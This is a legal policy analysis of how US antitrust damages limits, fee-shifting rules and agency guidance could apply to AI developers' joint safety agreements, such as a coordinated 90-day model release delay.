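A developer that loses a rule-of-reason case owes the same treble damages as a company that fixed prices in secret. Congress can change the damages without changing the test for liability. The agreement would still be unlawful and a judge could still order the developers to end it, but they would pay only what the plaintiffs lost, or nothing. Congress has written several clauses of this kind, and the Supreme Court created a similar rule in 1922.

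### Ventures that give notice

The 1984 Act that guarantees rule-of-reason review for joint research also limits damages, provided the venture has notified the Justice Department and the FTC. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, anyone who wins a suit over such a venture recovers actual damages, interest and legal fees instead of three times the loss. The same limit applies to suits that state attorneys general bring on behalf of residents and to claims under state laws that forbid similar conduct, so customers cannot avoid it by suing under California law.

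The clause replaces the awards in sections 4 and 4C of the Clayton Act but does not mention section 4A, which lets the federal government sue over its own purchases. In 1984 the government could recover only its actual loss, so there was nothing to reduce. Congress raised that award to treble damages in 1990 but did not amend the 1984 Act to match. A developer that sells to federal agencies would apparently still face treble damages if the government sued.

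The limit covers only suits filed after the notice takes effect, so customers who sue earlier can still claim treble damages. The notice takes effect when one of the agencies publishes it in the Federal Register or, if neither does so in time, 30 days after they receive it. The subscribers of September 2026 sued six days after Amodei's essay appeared, so a statute on safety agreements should probably start the protection on the day the notice is filed. To keep the limit, members must also report any change in membership within 90 days. They lose it for conduct that violates an earlier antitrust order against the venture. For example, if a judge told three developers to stop a joint delay and they carried on, their customers could claim three times the loss.

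Agreement C, the joint 90-day delay, falls outside the Act, so Congress would have to extend the Act to cover it or copy the damages clause into a new law.

Since 2004 the limit has also covered organizations that write technical standards, but not the companies that help write them and stand to profit from the result. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) helps explain the distinction. Hydrolevel made a safety device for boilers. An official of a competing manufacturer was vice-chairman of the Society's subcommittee on that part of its safety code. He and the chairman arranged for the Society to issue a letter suggesting that devices like Hydrolevel's broke the code, and the competitor's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying them. The Supreme Court held the Society liable regardless of whether the two men had meant to benefit it. Treble damages against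 a nonprofit in such a case fall mostly on members who knew nothing of the scheme, whereas the competitor had a direct motive to misuse the standard.

For agreement B, the common tests, the Act oddly seems to favour a closed procedure over an open one that would let Cohere take part. The three developers risk treble damages for any violation in the process if they write the tests through an open standards body, but only single damages if they write them as a private research venture and give notice.

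### Single damages for the first company to confess

A cartel member that is first to report the cartel can escape criminal prosecution under the Justice Department's leniency program, but its customers can still sue. The American Antitrust Institute (2021), a group that favours strong enforcement, explains that a company that came forward could face up to three times the damages caused by the entire conspiracy. In 2004, Congress reduced this deterrent to confessing with the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act (ACPERA).

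ACPERA removes both trebling and joint liability for the company that confesses. A successful leniency applicant owes a customer only the part of the actual loss that comes from the applicant's own sales. The other cartel members remain jointly and severally liable for the whole, so customers can usually still collect everything from them. The applicant's limit covers similar state-law claims, but not a suit in which a state seeks its own losses as a buyer. Congress let the Act lapse in June 2020, then revived it that October and made it permanent.

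Developers that had announced their agreement in public would have no use for a leniency program. But ACPERA's rule limiting damages to the losses on a company's own sales would be valuable in a statute on safety agreements. The 1984 research act does not mention joint liability, so each member of a notified venture is still liable for the losses of its rivals' customers. Congress could apply the ACPERA rule to every member of a safety agreement.

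ACPERA's conditions are a worse model. The applicant must give the plaintiffs a full account of what it knows, hand over all potentially relevant documents and help secure its employees as witnesses. A judge then decides whether this cooperation was satisfactory and timely. According to *Why ACPERA Isn't Working and How to Fix It* (2019), an applicant cannot tell until late in the litigation whether it will qualify. Developers signing a safety agreement would need to know years earlier.

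### Certificates for exporters

The Export Trading Company Act of 1982 combines an immunity with a limit on damages. An American exporter that wants to cooperate with competitors on foreign sales applies to the Secretary of Commerce for a certificate of review. The Secretary has 90 days to decide and needs the Attorney General's agreement to issue one. Nobody may prosecute or bring an ordinary antitrust suit over conduct that complied with a certificate in force at the time. The Attorney General can still sue to stop "clear and irreparable harm to the national interest".

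An injured person can also sue, but only for breach of the standards the Secretary applied. The court presumes that certified conduct meets those standards. A plaintiff who overcomes the presumption can obtain an injunction, actual damages, interest and legal fees. The plaintiff must sue within two years of learning of the breach and no later than four years after the injury.

A certified exporter has much more certainty than a member of a notified venture, because the government has already checked its plan against the test a court would use. Anyone aggrieved by a certificate has 30 days to challenge it in court, so opponents can object early.

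Congress could not simply extend these certificates to safety agreements. One standard in *15 USC 4013* is that the conduct must not substantially lessen competition within the United States. Exporters can meet it because foreign buyers pay the higher prices, but American customers would bear much of the burden of agreement C. A certificate for AI would need a different standard, perhaps that a delay is likely to reduce a listed risk and lasts no longer than necessary. Before the delay, an official would decide the question that a jury would decide years afterwards under S. 5105. Ninety days is too long to wait for a certificate in an emergency, although developers could have a standing agreement certified in advance.

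### No damages at all

Congress abolished antitrust damages against local governments in 1984. Two years earlier, in *Community Communications v. Boulder*, the Supreme Court had ruled that cities had no automatic exemption from antitrust law. In January 1984 a federal jury in Illinois awarded a property company $9.5 million against a county, a village and several officials after the two governments had denied it sewer service. Trebling raised the award to $28.5 million. A judge threw out the verdict, but only after Congress had passed the law.

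The U.S. *Local Government Antitrust Act of 1984* bars plaintiffs from recovering damages, interest, costs or legal fees under sections 4, 4A or 4C of the Clayton Act from a local government or officials acting for it. Plaintiffs can still seek an injunction. Two years later, Congress gave hospital panels that review doctors' work conditional protection from damages.

In the 1984 Act, Congress also protected private persons against damages claims based on "official action directed by a local government". A similar clause could protect developers that held back a model because a federal official had told them to, while still letting judges end the delay. In suits already pending when the Act passed, a court could apply the ban on damages if the defendant showed that fairness required it, but an existing jury verdict counted against doing so. Congress could apply the same rule to the subscribers'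 suit.

The Supreme Court created its own bar on damages in *Keogh v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1922). A manufacturer claimed that railways had conspired to fix freight rates, which the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' regulator, had approved as reasonable. The Court refused him damages, partly because an award would have worked like a private discount that his competitors would not receive. The *Keogh* rule does not bar injunctions. When the state of Georgia sued a group of railways in the 1940s, it could seek an injunction but not damages, as the Court later explained in *Hawaii v. Standard Oil* (1972).

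The Court reconsidered *Keogh* in *Square D v. Niagara Frontier Tariff Bureau* (1986). Shippers had accused trucking companies of fixing rates between the United States and Canada without following the agreements that the Commission had approved. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, the government had brought a parallel case and settled it with a consent decree. The Justice Department supported the shippers, arguing in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners* that none of the reasons given for the rule in 1922 was still persuasive. The Court kept the rule, and the shippers got no treble damages, according to Casemine's *Affirmation of Keogh*.

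The government may still be able to seek money when private damages are barred. In 2010 the Justice Department accused KeySpan, an electricity producer in New York, of using a financial swap to weaken competition. Wolters Kluwer's *Can the Justice Department Seek Disgorgement for a Sherman Act Violation?* explains that an injunction would have been pointless, because the swap had expired and KeySpan no longer owned the power plants, and that *Keogh* stood in the way of private damages. The Department therefore sought disgorgement, which makes a defendant give up its profit, for the first time under the Sherman Act. A statute that banned only "damages" might let the Department seek disgorgement from an AI developer too.

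No agency approves the prices or release dates of AI models, so *Keogh* does not help developers now. If Congress created an agency to approve safety agreements, defendants would surely argue that its approval also barred damages, so the statute should say whether it does.

A ban on damages comes close to full immunity when the delay is short. Few judges would decide an injunction suit during a 90-day delay, so the model would usually be on sale before the ruling. Customers could stop the next delay but would get no compensation for the previous one. Class action lawyers would have little reason to take the case.

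| | What triggers the limit | What a plaintiff can still recover | Joint liability | Injunctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and production ventures | Notice to the agencies | Actual loss plus interest | Remains | Available |
| Leniency applicants | Leniency agreement and satisfactory cooperation | Actual loss from the applicant's own sales | Ends for the applicant | Available |
| Certified exporters | Certificate from the Secretary of Commerce | Actual loss plus interest, for breach of the standards | Not mentioned | Available |
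| Local governments | Being a local government or acting for one | No damages | Not relevant | Available |
| *Keogh* rule | A regulator's approval of the rate | No damages | Not relevant | Available |

### A $300 million loss

Suppose customers prove that a delay under agreement C cost them $300 million, and one of the three developers has already settled for $100 million. Courts treble the loss before subtracting settlements, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Flintkote v. Lysfjord* (1957). Under ordinary law, the other two developers would owe $900 million minus $100 million, or $800 million, and the customers could collect the full amount from either one. Under single damages, the two would owe $300 million minus $100 million, or $200 million.

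The order in which courts treble damages and subtract settlements affects whether plaintiffs settle. If courts subtracted the settlement first, the two developers would owe three times $200 million, or $600 million. Each dollar that customers accepted in settlement would then reduce their trial award by three dollars, so few would settle early. Under single damages, the order makes no difference.

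The result for a small developer depends more on joint liability. Suppose customers of the largest developer lost $200 million, customers of the second lost $80 million and customers of the smallest lost $20 million, and only the largest developer settled.

| Rule | Owed by the other two | Most the smallest could have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Treble damages, joint liability | $800 million | $800 million |
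| Treble damages, own customers only | $300 million | $60 million |
| Single damages, joint liability | $200 million | $200 million |
| Single damages, own customers only | $100 million | $20 million |

The smallest developer is better off owing treble damages on its own customers' losses than single damages on the losses of every developer's customers. Customers do worse without joint liability, because the other developers don't have to make up the shortfall when one settles for too little. After such a settlement, if each developer owes only its own customers' actual losses, customers recover $200 million of the $300 million they lost.

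These figures are awards after a trial, and nearly every successful case settles before trial. If both sides think the customers have a one in four chance of winning, the remaining claim is worth about $200 million with trebling and $50 million without it. Under single damages, the first developer would probably not have paid $100 million, because the whole case would have been worth about $75 million.

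Interest slightly narrows the gap between single and treble damages. The Clayton Act allows interest for the time before judgment only in unusual cases, such as when a defendant delays in bad faith, but the 1984 research act normally grants it from the earliest date when injury can be shown. At 4 percent a year, a $300 million loss grows to about $365 million in five years. The ordinary treble award of $900 million is then about two and a half times as large, instead of three.

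### Why the law trebles damages

Economists usually defend trebling with a rule from William Landes's 1983 article on antitrust penalties. *Not Treble Damages* (Connor and Lande 2015) explains that the ideal penalty under this rule equals the net harm to others divided by the chance that the authorities or plaintiffs detect the violation and prove it. If a cartel overcharges customers by $100 and has a one in three chance of having to pay, a $100 penalty costs it about $33 on average, so price-fixing is still profitable. The penalty has to reach $300 to remove the profit. Connor and Lande cite estimates that the chance for cartels is only 20 to 25 percent, which would justify penalties of four to five times the harm.

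The 1984 Act lowers the penalty for ventures that disclose themselves through a public notice. A good argument for this is that nobody has to detect a safety agreement that the developers have announced. S. 5105 keeps its notices confidential, so a damages limit in that bill would lower the penalty without the public disclosure that justifies it.

Connor and Lande argue, however, that plaintiffs often struggle to prove market power or define a market even when the conduct is public, and that the damages multiplier should therefore always exceed one. If customers with a valid claim over a joint delay would win half the time, Landes's rule calls for double damages.

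The rule also partly supports the developers, because it counts net harm. Suppose agreement C costs customers $300 million but reduces the risk of a disaster by an amount worth $500 million to everyone else. The net harm is then negative, and the ideal penalty is zero. If the delay does nothing for safety, the net harm is at least $300 million, and the ideal penalty is higher still because customers may fail to prove their case. Single damages, which are too high for a delay that works and probably too low for one that doesn't, make sense as a compromise if courts cannot reliably tell the two apart.

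Single damages also depend on what customers lose, not on what developers gain. If the three developers saved $400 million in training costs by delaying, they could pay the full $300 million and still be $100 million better off. Landes's approach would accept that outcome because the companies gain more than the customers lose, but customers who wanted the new model might object.

### What victims of cartels recover

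Treble damages are rare in practice. Connor and Lande found only 25 final verdicts in cartel cases since 1890 that calculated an overcharge and survived appeal. To find out what settlements are worth, they took 71 cartels discovered between 1990 and mid-2014 that had faced a completed private suit in the United States. They divided what each cartel's American customers recovered by a neutral scholar's estimate of the overcharge. Buyers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, had overpaid by about $80 million and recovered $82.5 million, or 103 percent.

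Most victims did much worse, with a median recovery of 37 percent of the overcharge. Customers got back what they had lost in only 14 of the 71 cases. Seven groups recovered more than double their loss, while 12 recovered less than a tenth of it. The simple average was 66 percent, but the average weighted by the size of the overcharge was 19 percent, because victims of the biggest cartels tended to recover the least.

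The median recovery was 52 percent in the 36 cases where the US government had already acted against the cartel, compared with 23 percent in the 29 cases that followed no government finding in the United States or Europe. Customers suing over a public safety agreement would probably not have a criminal conviction to rely on, so the lower figure is the better guide. Even that may be too high, because price-fixing is easier to condemn than a delay for safety.

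The figures are rough. Connor and Lande flagged the sales estimates for 30 of the cartels as less reliable, and without those cases the median rises to 42 percent and the weighted average to 31 percent. They ignored coupons and discounts that they could not easily value, which understates the recoveries, but they also did not adjust for the years between the overcharge and the payment, which overstates them. The highest recovery in the sample, 365 percent in a synthetic rubber case, falls to about 166 percent after that adjustment. Both men are affiliated with the American Antitrust Institute, but the overcharge estimates mostly came from other economists' published research.

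The low recoveries may be partly due to how judges review class settlements. Since *City of Detroit v. Grinnell* (1974), most courts have compared a proposed settlement with single damages and ignored the trebling. Connor and Lande cite law professor Christopher Leslie, who concludes that courts have in effect already detrebled antitrust damages.

Supporters of a limit could argue from this that single damages would change little. But Connor and Lande argue that because violators already pay too little, Congress should not reduce damages for rule-of-reason cases or for relatively public violations, the two categories that would include most safety agreements. If settlements move in proportion to the award at trial, detrebling would cut the median recovery from 37 percent of the loss to about 12 percent, or from $111 million to $37 million on a $300 million loss. If lawyers and judges already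 negotiate from single damages, the fall would be smaller. The study cannot show which is true because all the cartels it compares were subject to treble damages.

Detrebling might also help some plaintiffs. Connor and Lande quote William Kovacic, a former FTC chairman, who suggested that judges worried about excessive awards may make liability harder to prove. With less money at stake, a judge might be more willing to let customers pursue a doubtful claim. Developers would then lose slightly more often but pay less each time.

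### What a developer would know in advance

A damages limit applies to the plaintiffs that Congress names. A limit copied from the 1984 Act would cover suits by customers and state attorneys general, as well as claims under similar state laws, and Congress could add the federal government's own damages claims. The limit would not affect criminal fines or FTC orders.

On the day they sign, the developers would know that a court could not multiply the loss, provided their notice was effective and covered the conduct. They still would not know whether the agreement was lawful, or how much customers would lose from a delay to a model that did not yet exist. But a board can use its own expected sales during a 90-day delay to estimate a plausible upper limit on what it might owe its own customers. That is much harder when the sum includes rivals' sales and the court triples it. A limit that also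 removes joint liability is therefore more useful for planning than the 1984 Act's limit, especially to a small company.

A limit on damages affects only the size of the award, so the customers can still survive a motion to dismiss, read the developers' internal messages and reach a jury. A ban on damages can end the damages claims at the start, as it did for the shippers in *Square D*, but a surviving injunction claim would still lead to discovery.

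A lower award makes a suit less attractive to the lawyers who would finance it. A law firm that takes a quarter of the recovery and has a one in four chance of winning a case over a $300 million loss can expect about $56 million with treble damages and $19 million with single damages. Either sum would probably pay for the economists and the years of work. If the loss were $30 million, the same firm could expect about $1.9 million with single damages, and many firms would decline the case. Single damages would therefore deter suits over small losses much more than suits over long delays to popular models.

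## Shifting legal fees

Lawyers who finance an antitrust suit consider its cost as well as what it may win, and Congress can change who pays that cost. In most American lawsuits each side pays its own lawyers, and a winner can ordinarily collect fees from the loser only if a statute allows it. The Clayton Act allows it only for plaintiffs. Under the U.S. Code's *Suits by persons injured* (2024), a winning customer recovers "the cost of suit, including a reasonable attorney's fee" on top of damages.

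Under the U.S. Code's *Injunctive relief for private parties; exception; costs*, a plaintiff who seeks an injunction instead of money recovers fees if it "substantially prevails", and some courts do not require a final judgment for that. In December 2024 a federal judge in Oregon temporarily blocked the merger of two supermarket chains, Kroger and Albertsons, at the request of the FTC, eight states and the District of Columbia. The companies abandoned the merger the next day. In February 2026 the judge held in *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Kroger Company et al* that the states were entitled to fees, though courts in two similar merger cases had refused them. If a state won an early order against agreement C, the joint 90-day delay, and the developers then released their models, they might have to pay the state's legal fees too.

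In *Byram Concretanks, Inc. v. Warren Concrete Products Co.* (1967), Judge Seitz explained why defendants who win antitrust suits do not recover their legal fees. A maker of septic tanks had sued its competitors and a New Jersey township's board of health, and lost as soon as it finished presenting its evidence. The trial judge called the suit baseless and ordered the manufacturer to pay the defendants' lawyers. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reversed that order, although it accepted that the manufacturer had behaved unconscionably. Congress had offered treble damages so that private plaintiffs would help enforce the law, and Seitz thought the risk of paying the other side's lawyers would weaken that incentive. Judges have more freedom today, because the Supreme Court confirmed in *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991) that they can make a party that litigates in bad faith pay the other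 side's fees.

### When a winning defendant recovers fees

Congress has departed from the ordinary rule for joint research ventures, certified exporters and hospital panels that review doctors' work.

For joint ventures under the 1984 research act, a judge must award fees to a defendant that substantially prevails if the claim was "frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation, or in bad faith". The same test applies to the plaintiff's conduct during the suit, so a customer who loses a reasonable claim could still owe fees for making abusive demands for documents. The judge may also reduce a winner's award to reflect the winner's own misconduct. Members must notify the government to get the limit on damages, but not to benefit from this clause. The clause covers only the Act's joint ventures and standards bodies, so it does not cover agreement C.

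The clause probably helps standards bodies most. In 2004, Congress found that they had little money to defend themselves and that plaintiffs could name them as codefendants even though, in the words of the U.S. Code, "the likelihood of their being held liable is remote". If a nonprofit wrote the tests for agreement B, a customer angry about a delayed model might sue it along with the developers. The fee clause would give the customer a reason not to sue the nonprofit.

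An exporter with a certificate of review gets a much stronger clause. If the court finds that the exporter's conduct met the standards for a certificate, the U.S. Code requires the plaintiff to pay the cost of the defence, even if the suit was reasonable. This is close to a full loser-pays rule. Because the award depends on that finding, the exporter might recover nothing if the judge dismissed the suit as filed too late.

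The strong clause is fairer to plaintiffs than it looks, because officials have already examined the exporter's plan and the government announces each application in the Federal Register, so anyone who sues has had a warning. That justification would not apply if Congress added the same clause to S. 5105, the 2026 AI bill, because the bill's notices are confidential and need no official's approval. Customers who sued would risk having to pay the developers' legal fees without knowing what the developers had told the government.

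The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 contains the narrowest of the three clauses. According to the U.S. Code, Congress found that the threat of treble damages "unreasonably discourages physicians" from reviewing one another's work. But the Code lets a hospital recover its fees only if it followed the Act's standards for a fair review and substantially prevailed, and if the plaintiff's claim or conduct met the same test as in the 1984 act. The standards include a reasonable effort to find out the facts and a proper hearing for the doctor. A hospital that met these standards and defeated a plausible claim would still pay its own lawyers.

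Another option is to let judges award fees to whichever side wins, as copyright law does. In *Fogerty v. Fantasy* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the "dual" standard, under which winning plaintiffs collected fees almost automatically but winning defendants had to show that the suit was frivolous or brought in bad faith. A similar clause for safety agreements would treat both sides alike, but neither side could predict the fee award when customers were deciding whether to sue.

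### When a suit is worth filing

The effect of each rule depends on how likely customers must be to win for a suit to be worth its cost. Suppose again that agreement C causes a $300 million loss, and that the customers would spend $20 million on the case and the developers $25 million.

Under ordinary law, customers who win receive $900 million, and the developers also repay the customers' $20 million in costs, so the customers end up $900 million better off than if they had never sued. If they lose, they are $20 million worse off. The suit breaks even when the chance of winning times $900 million equals the chance of losing times $20 million. The chance of winning is then 20 ÷ (900 + 20), or about 2.2 percent.

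With single damages, a win is worth $300 million and a loss still costs $20 million, so the threshold rises to 20 ÷ (300 + 20), or about 6.3 percent. If the customers must also pay the developers' $25 million in legal fees when they lose, a loss costs $45 million and the threshold rises to 45 ÷ (300 + 45), or about 13 percent.

| Rule | Gain from winning | Cost of losing | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
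| Treble damages, ordinary fee rule | $900 million | $20 million | 2.2% |
| Treble damages, full loser-pays | $900 million | $45 million | 4.8% |
| Single damages, ordinary fee rule | $300 million | $20 million | 6.3% |
| Single damages, loser pays if frivolous | $300 million | $22.5 million | 7.0% |
| Single damages, full loser-pays | $300 million | $45 million | 13.0% |

The fourth row assumes that judges would find one losing suit in ten frivolous. If they lost, the customers would expect to pay a tenth of the developers' $25 million, or $2.5 million. This raises the threshold only from 6.3 to 7 percent. With treble damages, it would rise from 2.2 to about 2.4 percent.

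Even these small increases are probably overestimates. Customers who challenge a joint delay have a serious legal argument, so a judge would have trouble calling their claim frivolous. A groundless suit tends to end on a motion to dismiss, long before the developers have spent $25 million. Judges can already punish bad faith, so the only claims the clause newly covers are weak ones brought in good faith.

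A full loser-pays rule makes more difference, but mostly to whether plaintiffs sue over weak or small claims. If both sides think the customers have a one in four chance of winning, then under single damages the customers should accept any settlement above $60 million, and the developers should pay up to $105 million. Loser-pays lowers both figures by about $19 million, compared with $150 million for going from treble to single damages.

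Legal fees in the supermarket case suggest that $20 million is a reasonable figure for a large antitrust plaintiff. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Plaintiff States' Petition for Attorneys' Fees and Costs* (2026), the states asked for about $10.3 million, including expenses. Their lawyers and support staff had spent roughly 15,000 hours on the case, even though the FTC handled most of the questioning at the hearing. Washington State, which sued separately, won $28.4 million, partly because the judge doubled the rates for the state's own lawyers.

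The $25 million assumed for the defence's legal fees may be too low. The states argued that if only a tenth of the two companies' merger costs went on lawyers, the companies' legal bill would be $150 million. That was a guess by a party trying to make its own bill look modest, but three developers with separate law firms could spend a great deal. If they spent $150 million, customers facing full loser-pays and single damages would need a 36 percent chance of winning to break even. A judge would award only reasonable fees, but the customers could not know that amount when they filed. Congress could limit what losing plaintiffs owe to the amount they spent on their own lawyers. In the example, the customers would then risk $40 million in total and need a chance of about 12 percent.

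### Who would stop suing

Loser-pays deters small companies most. Suppose a startup loses $10 million because cloud companies will not serve a developer that has not passed the tests in agreement B. If it spends $20 million on the suit and the developers spend $25 million, as before, it needs a 40 percent chance of winning to break even on average under ordinary law and 67 percent with single damages. Adding full loser-pays raises that to 82 percent. The startup might spend less than $20 million, but it cannot control what the developers spend. It may also decide not to bring a suit that would be profitable on average, because a $25 million bill could bankrupt it.

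Individual customers have even less reason to accept the risk. The four subscribers who sued in September 2026 may each have lost a few hundred dollars at most, and they would not sue if they risked owing millions in fees. They also could not pay, so the developers would be unable to collect the award. A loser-pays rule would work in class actions only if the statute made the lawyers or their financial backers liable.

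Class action firms can bear that liability better than a startup can, because they spread their losses over many cases and may be able to buy insurance, but the rule would still affect which cases they take. Suppose a firm pays the $20 million in costs and, if it wins, keeps a quarter of what the developers owe. Under single damages, the developers would owe $320 million including fees, so the firm would receive $80 million and need a 25 percent chance of winning to break even. If it must also cover the developers' fees when it loses, it needs about a 43 percent chance. Many firms would probably decline a case about a new kind of agreement if they needed that high a chance of winning, even if they could afford to lose.

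Supporters of fee-shifting can reply that the frivolousness test protects all these plaintiffs, because a startup with a reasonable claim owes nothing if it loses. The Supreme Court supported this reading in *Christiansburg Garment v. EEOC* (1978), a civil rights case, when it adopted a similar test and warned judges not to assume that a claim was unreasonable because it had failed. The reply is largely right, but then the clause does little for the developers. The clause still burdens plaintiffs somewhat, because a startup that cannot survive a $25 million bill may worry about even a small chance that a judge will find its claim frivolous.

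States face less risk than private plaintiffs of having to pay a winning defendant's legal fees. When an attorney general sues on behalf of residents, the U.S. Code's *Actions by State attorneys general* lets the judge award those fees only if the official acted "in bad faith, vexatiously, wantonly, or for oppressive reasons". An honest but unreasonable suit does not meet that test, and the judge can refuse fees even when the test is met. The 1984 act's fee clause overrides the ordinary rules for private suits but does not mention this one, so the rule for states apparently still applies.

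States also gain from the ordinary rule when they win. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Makes Kroger Pay for the Fight* (2026) presented the state's fee request as a sign that states would act where federal enforcers would not. The money is slow to arrive, though. Bott's *AGs Defend $10M Fee Bid In Kroger-Albertsons Merger Case* (2026) reported in June that the companies were still disputing the amount because they thought the states had played a minimal role. A statute that took away the winning plaintiff's fees would weaken state enforcement more than any frivolousness clause would. It would barely affect a $300 million class action, where the $20 million in fees is small beside the damages.

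### Government suits and the question of legality

Fee-shifting does little to deter the federal government from suing. Congress funds the Justice Department and the FTC through annual budgets, and neither agency relies on fee awards. The U.S. Code's *Suits by United States; amount of recovery; prejudgment interest* (2024) grants the government treble damages and "the cost of suit" without mentioning attorney's fees, and the FTC Act has no fee clause. A losing agency may sometimes owe fees, because the Equal Access to Justice Act makes the United States liable under fee statutes to the same extent as anyone else. But unless the agency acted in bad faith, the money usually comes from a general Treasury fund, not the agency's budget. Officials who believe agreement C harms customers would be unlikely to drop a case over the risk of owing fees. Fee clauses for civil suits have no effect on criminal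 prosecutions.

Fee awards also come too late to give developers much legal certainty. Under the 1984 act, the judge awards fees at the end of the case, so developers who recover $25 million would already have disclosed their internal messages in discovery.

A fee award also would not establish whether the developers' agreement was lawful. A judge might find a claim frivolous because the plaintiff never bought a subscription. The developers would recover their fees from that plaintiff, but a customer who had bought a subscription could still sue over the same delay.

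## Choosing which enforcers stay free to act

Any level of protection, from full immunity to fee-shifting, can apply to some enforcers and not others. Congress could bar the federal government from suing but still let customers sue, or do the reverse. For a developer, this choice can matter more than the strength of the protection.

### Protection from the federal agencies only

Federal agencies can grant a limited protection without Congress by announcing what they don't intend to challenge. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* (April 2014) gave three reasons for tolerating exchanges of threat reports. Companies nearly always share these reports to protect their networks, the information is technical, and it is unlikely to help anyone raise prices or cut output. But the statement does not limit anyone's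 liability. The law firm Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) pointed out that a company that shared sensitive business information by mistake, in good faith, would have no protection.

In a business review letter, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division tells a company whether it currently intends to sue over a specific plan the company has described. The 2014 statement relied on a 2000 letter to the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit whose program let energy companies exchange security test results and, eventually, live reports of attacks. The Division had no objection as long as participants did not discuss prices, purchasing or "future product innovation". According to Venable, the program also barred participants from discussing any company's capacity or future plans and from recommending for or against a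 manufacturer's products.

Safety agreements would have trouble meeting those conditions. The threat reports in agreement A would pass easily, but test results for an unreleased model are information about a future product, so a letter on the same terms might cover only tests of models already on sale. Lawfare noted that when OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released ones, possibly because they feared attention from regulators. The common tests in agreement B evaluate each member's products, and the joint 90-day delay in agreement C concerns only future plans. The Division could write a letter with different conditions, but the 2000 letter would give it little support.

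The Division can also withdraw a letter it has issued. It relaunched the business review program on July 8, 2026, and four weeks later withdrew a 1987 letter to Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises investors on how to vote their shares (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). The Department says it "remains completely free to bring whatever action" it later thinks necessary, according to *DOJ Withdraws Longstanding Business Review Letter Issued To Institutional Shareholder Services*, a law firm's note on Mondaq. It objected that ISS had moved into corporate consulting and that ISS and its main rival, Glass Lewis, together held more than 90 percent of the market. The ISS letter lasted 39 years, but a letter about frontier AI would probably go out of date much sooner, and its recipients would also be a few companies that dominate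 their market.

The letter did not bind the states. Florida's attorney general had already sued ISS and Glass Lewis in November 2025 under Florida's antitrust and consumer protection laws, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Withdraws Antitrust Guidance For Proxy Advisory Industry*. The suit alleged that the two firms had coordinated on environmental and diversity factors in their voting advice.

A letter would still nearly remove the risk of prison because, according to its regulations, the Division has never brought a criminal case against a company that fully disclosed its plan and received a favourable answer. The FTC's rules on advisory opinions go a little further. If the commissioners revoke an opinion they issued, they will not proceed against a company that relied on it in good faith and stops promptly. Advice from FTC staff carries no such promise. According to Mondaq's commentary on AI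 safety collaboration, guidance may persuade judges in private and state cases but does not bind them.

The "narrow waiver" that Amodei requested would have the same limits if the executive branch issued it alone, because a President cannot cancel the rights to sue that Congress gave customers and states.

### What federal officials have offered

The officials who would write a letter or new guidance think that existing law is mostly adequate. *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* (Koenig, 2026) reported that Stanley Woodward, the Associate Attorney General, took over direct oversight of the Antitrust Division in late June 2026. In September he said that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance for threats from AI. The Argentine outlet Perfil, in *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, also quotes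 him as saying that no developer had yet requested the meeting he was offering. Koenig reported that companies had approached federal regulators by early October.

According to Mondaq, Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Division under President Biden, likewise thinks legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". He also said that AI companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products. These statements are consistent if he means that companies may exchange warnings but should each decide their own pace. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous products. Her successor, Andrew Ferguson, has been the most hostile, calling a combination of regulation and an exemption "moat-digging".

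These views come from people who have left office or may soon do so. The Division had three heads in the first seven months of 2026, and in July the President nominated a fourth, Adam Candeub, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

The agencies do not seem to have issued any guidance on AI safety agreements since October. In mid-November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, were still asking for it. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance or, as one put it, "prompt (!)" answers to requests for letters. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and did not publish a count, so the survey is only a rough guide to opinion among antitrust lawyers. One contributor preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can easily amend or withdraw it, though a developer planning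 a two-year agreement would see that as a drawback.

The broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the 2014 statement cites throughout, have also not been replaced. New ones would help developers predict the actions of the agencies but not those of class action lawyers.

### Barring private damages and keeping public suits

Congress took the opposite approach with the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986, which protects hospital panels that review doctors' work. The case of Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, shows why Congress was worried. He had set up a competing practice instead of joining the town's main clinic. Doctors from the clinic then took part in a review that threatened his right to treat patients at the hospital. He sued, a jury awarded him $650,000 on his antitrust claims, and the judge trebled the award. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988),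 the Supreme Court upheld his right to sue, but Congress had already changed the law for later reviews.

A panel that meets the Act's standards for a fair review is not liable for damages under federal or state law, except in civil rights claims. Courts presume that the panel met the standards unless the doctor proves otherwise. The Act expressly preserves suits by the United States and by state attorneys general, including parens patriae suits. The doctor can still ask for an injunction, because the Act bars only damages.

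If Congress copied this for agreement C, it would end class actions for damages, but developers could still owe large sums. Suppose individual subscribers bore $60 million of a $300 million loss. They could not sue for it themselves, but their attorneys general could claim $180 million for them after trebling. Businesses that lost the other $240 million would get nothing, because parens patriae suits do not cover them. There seems to be little reason to treat the two groups so differently.

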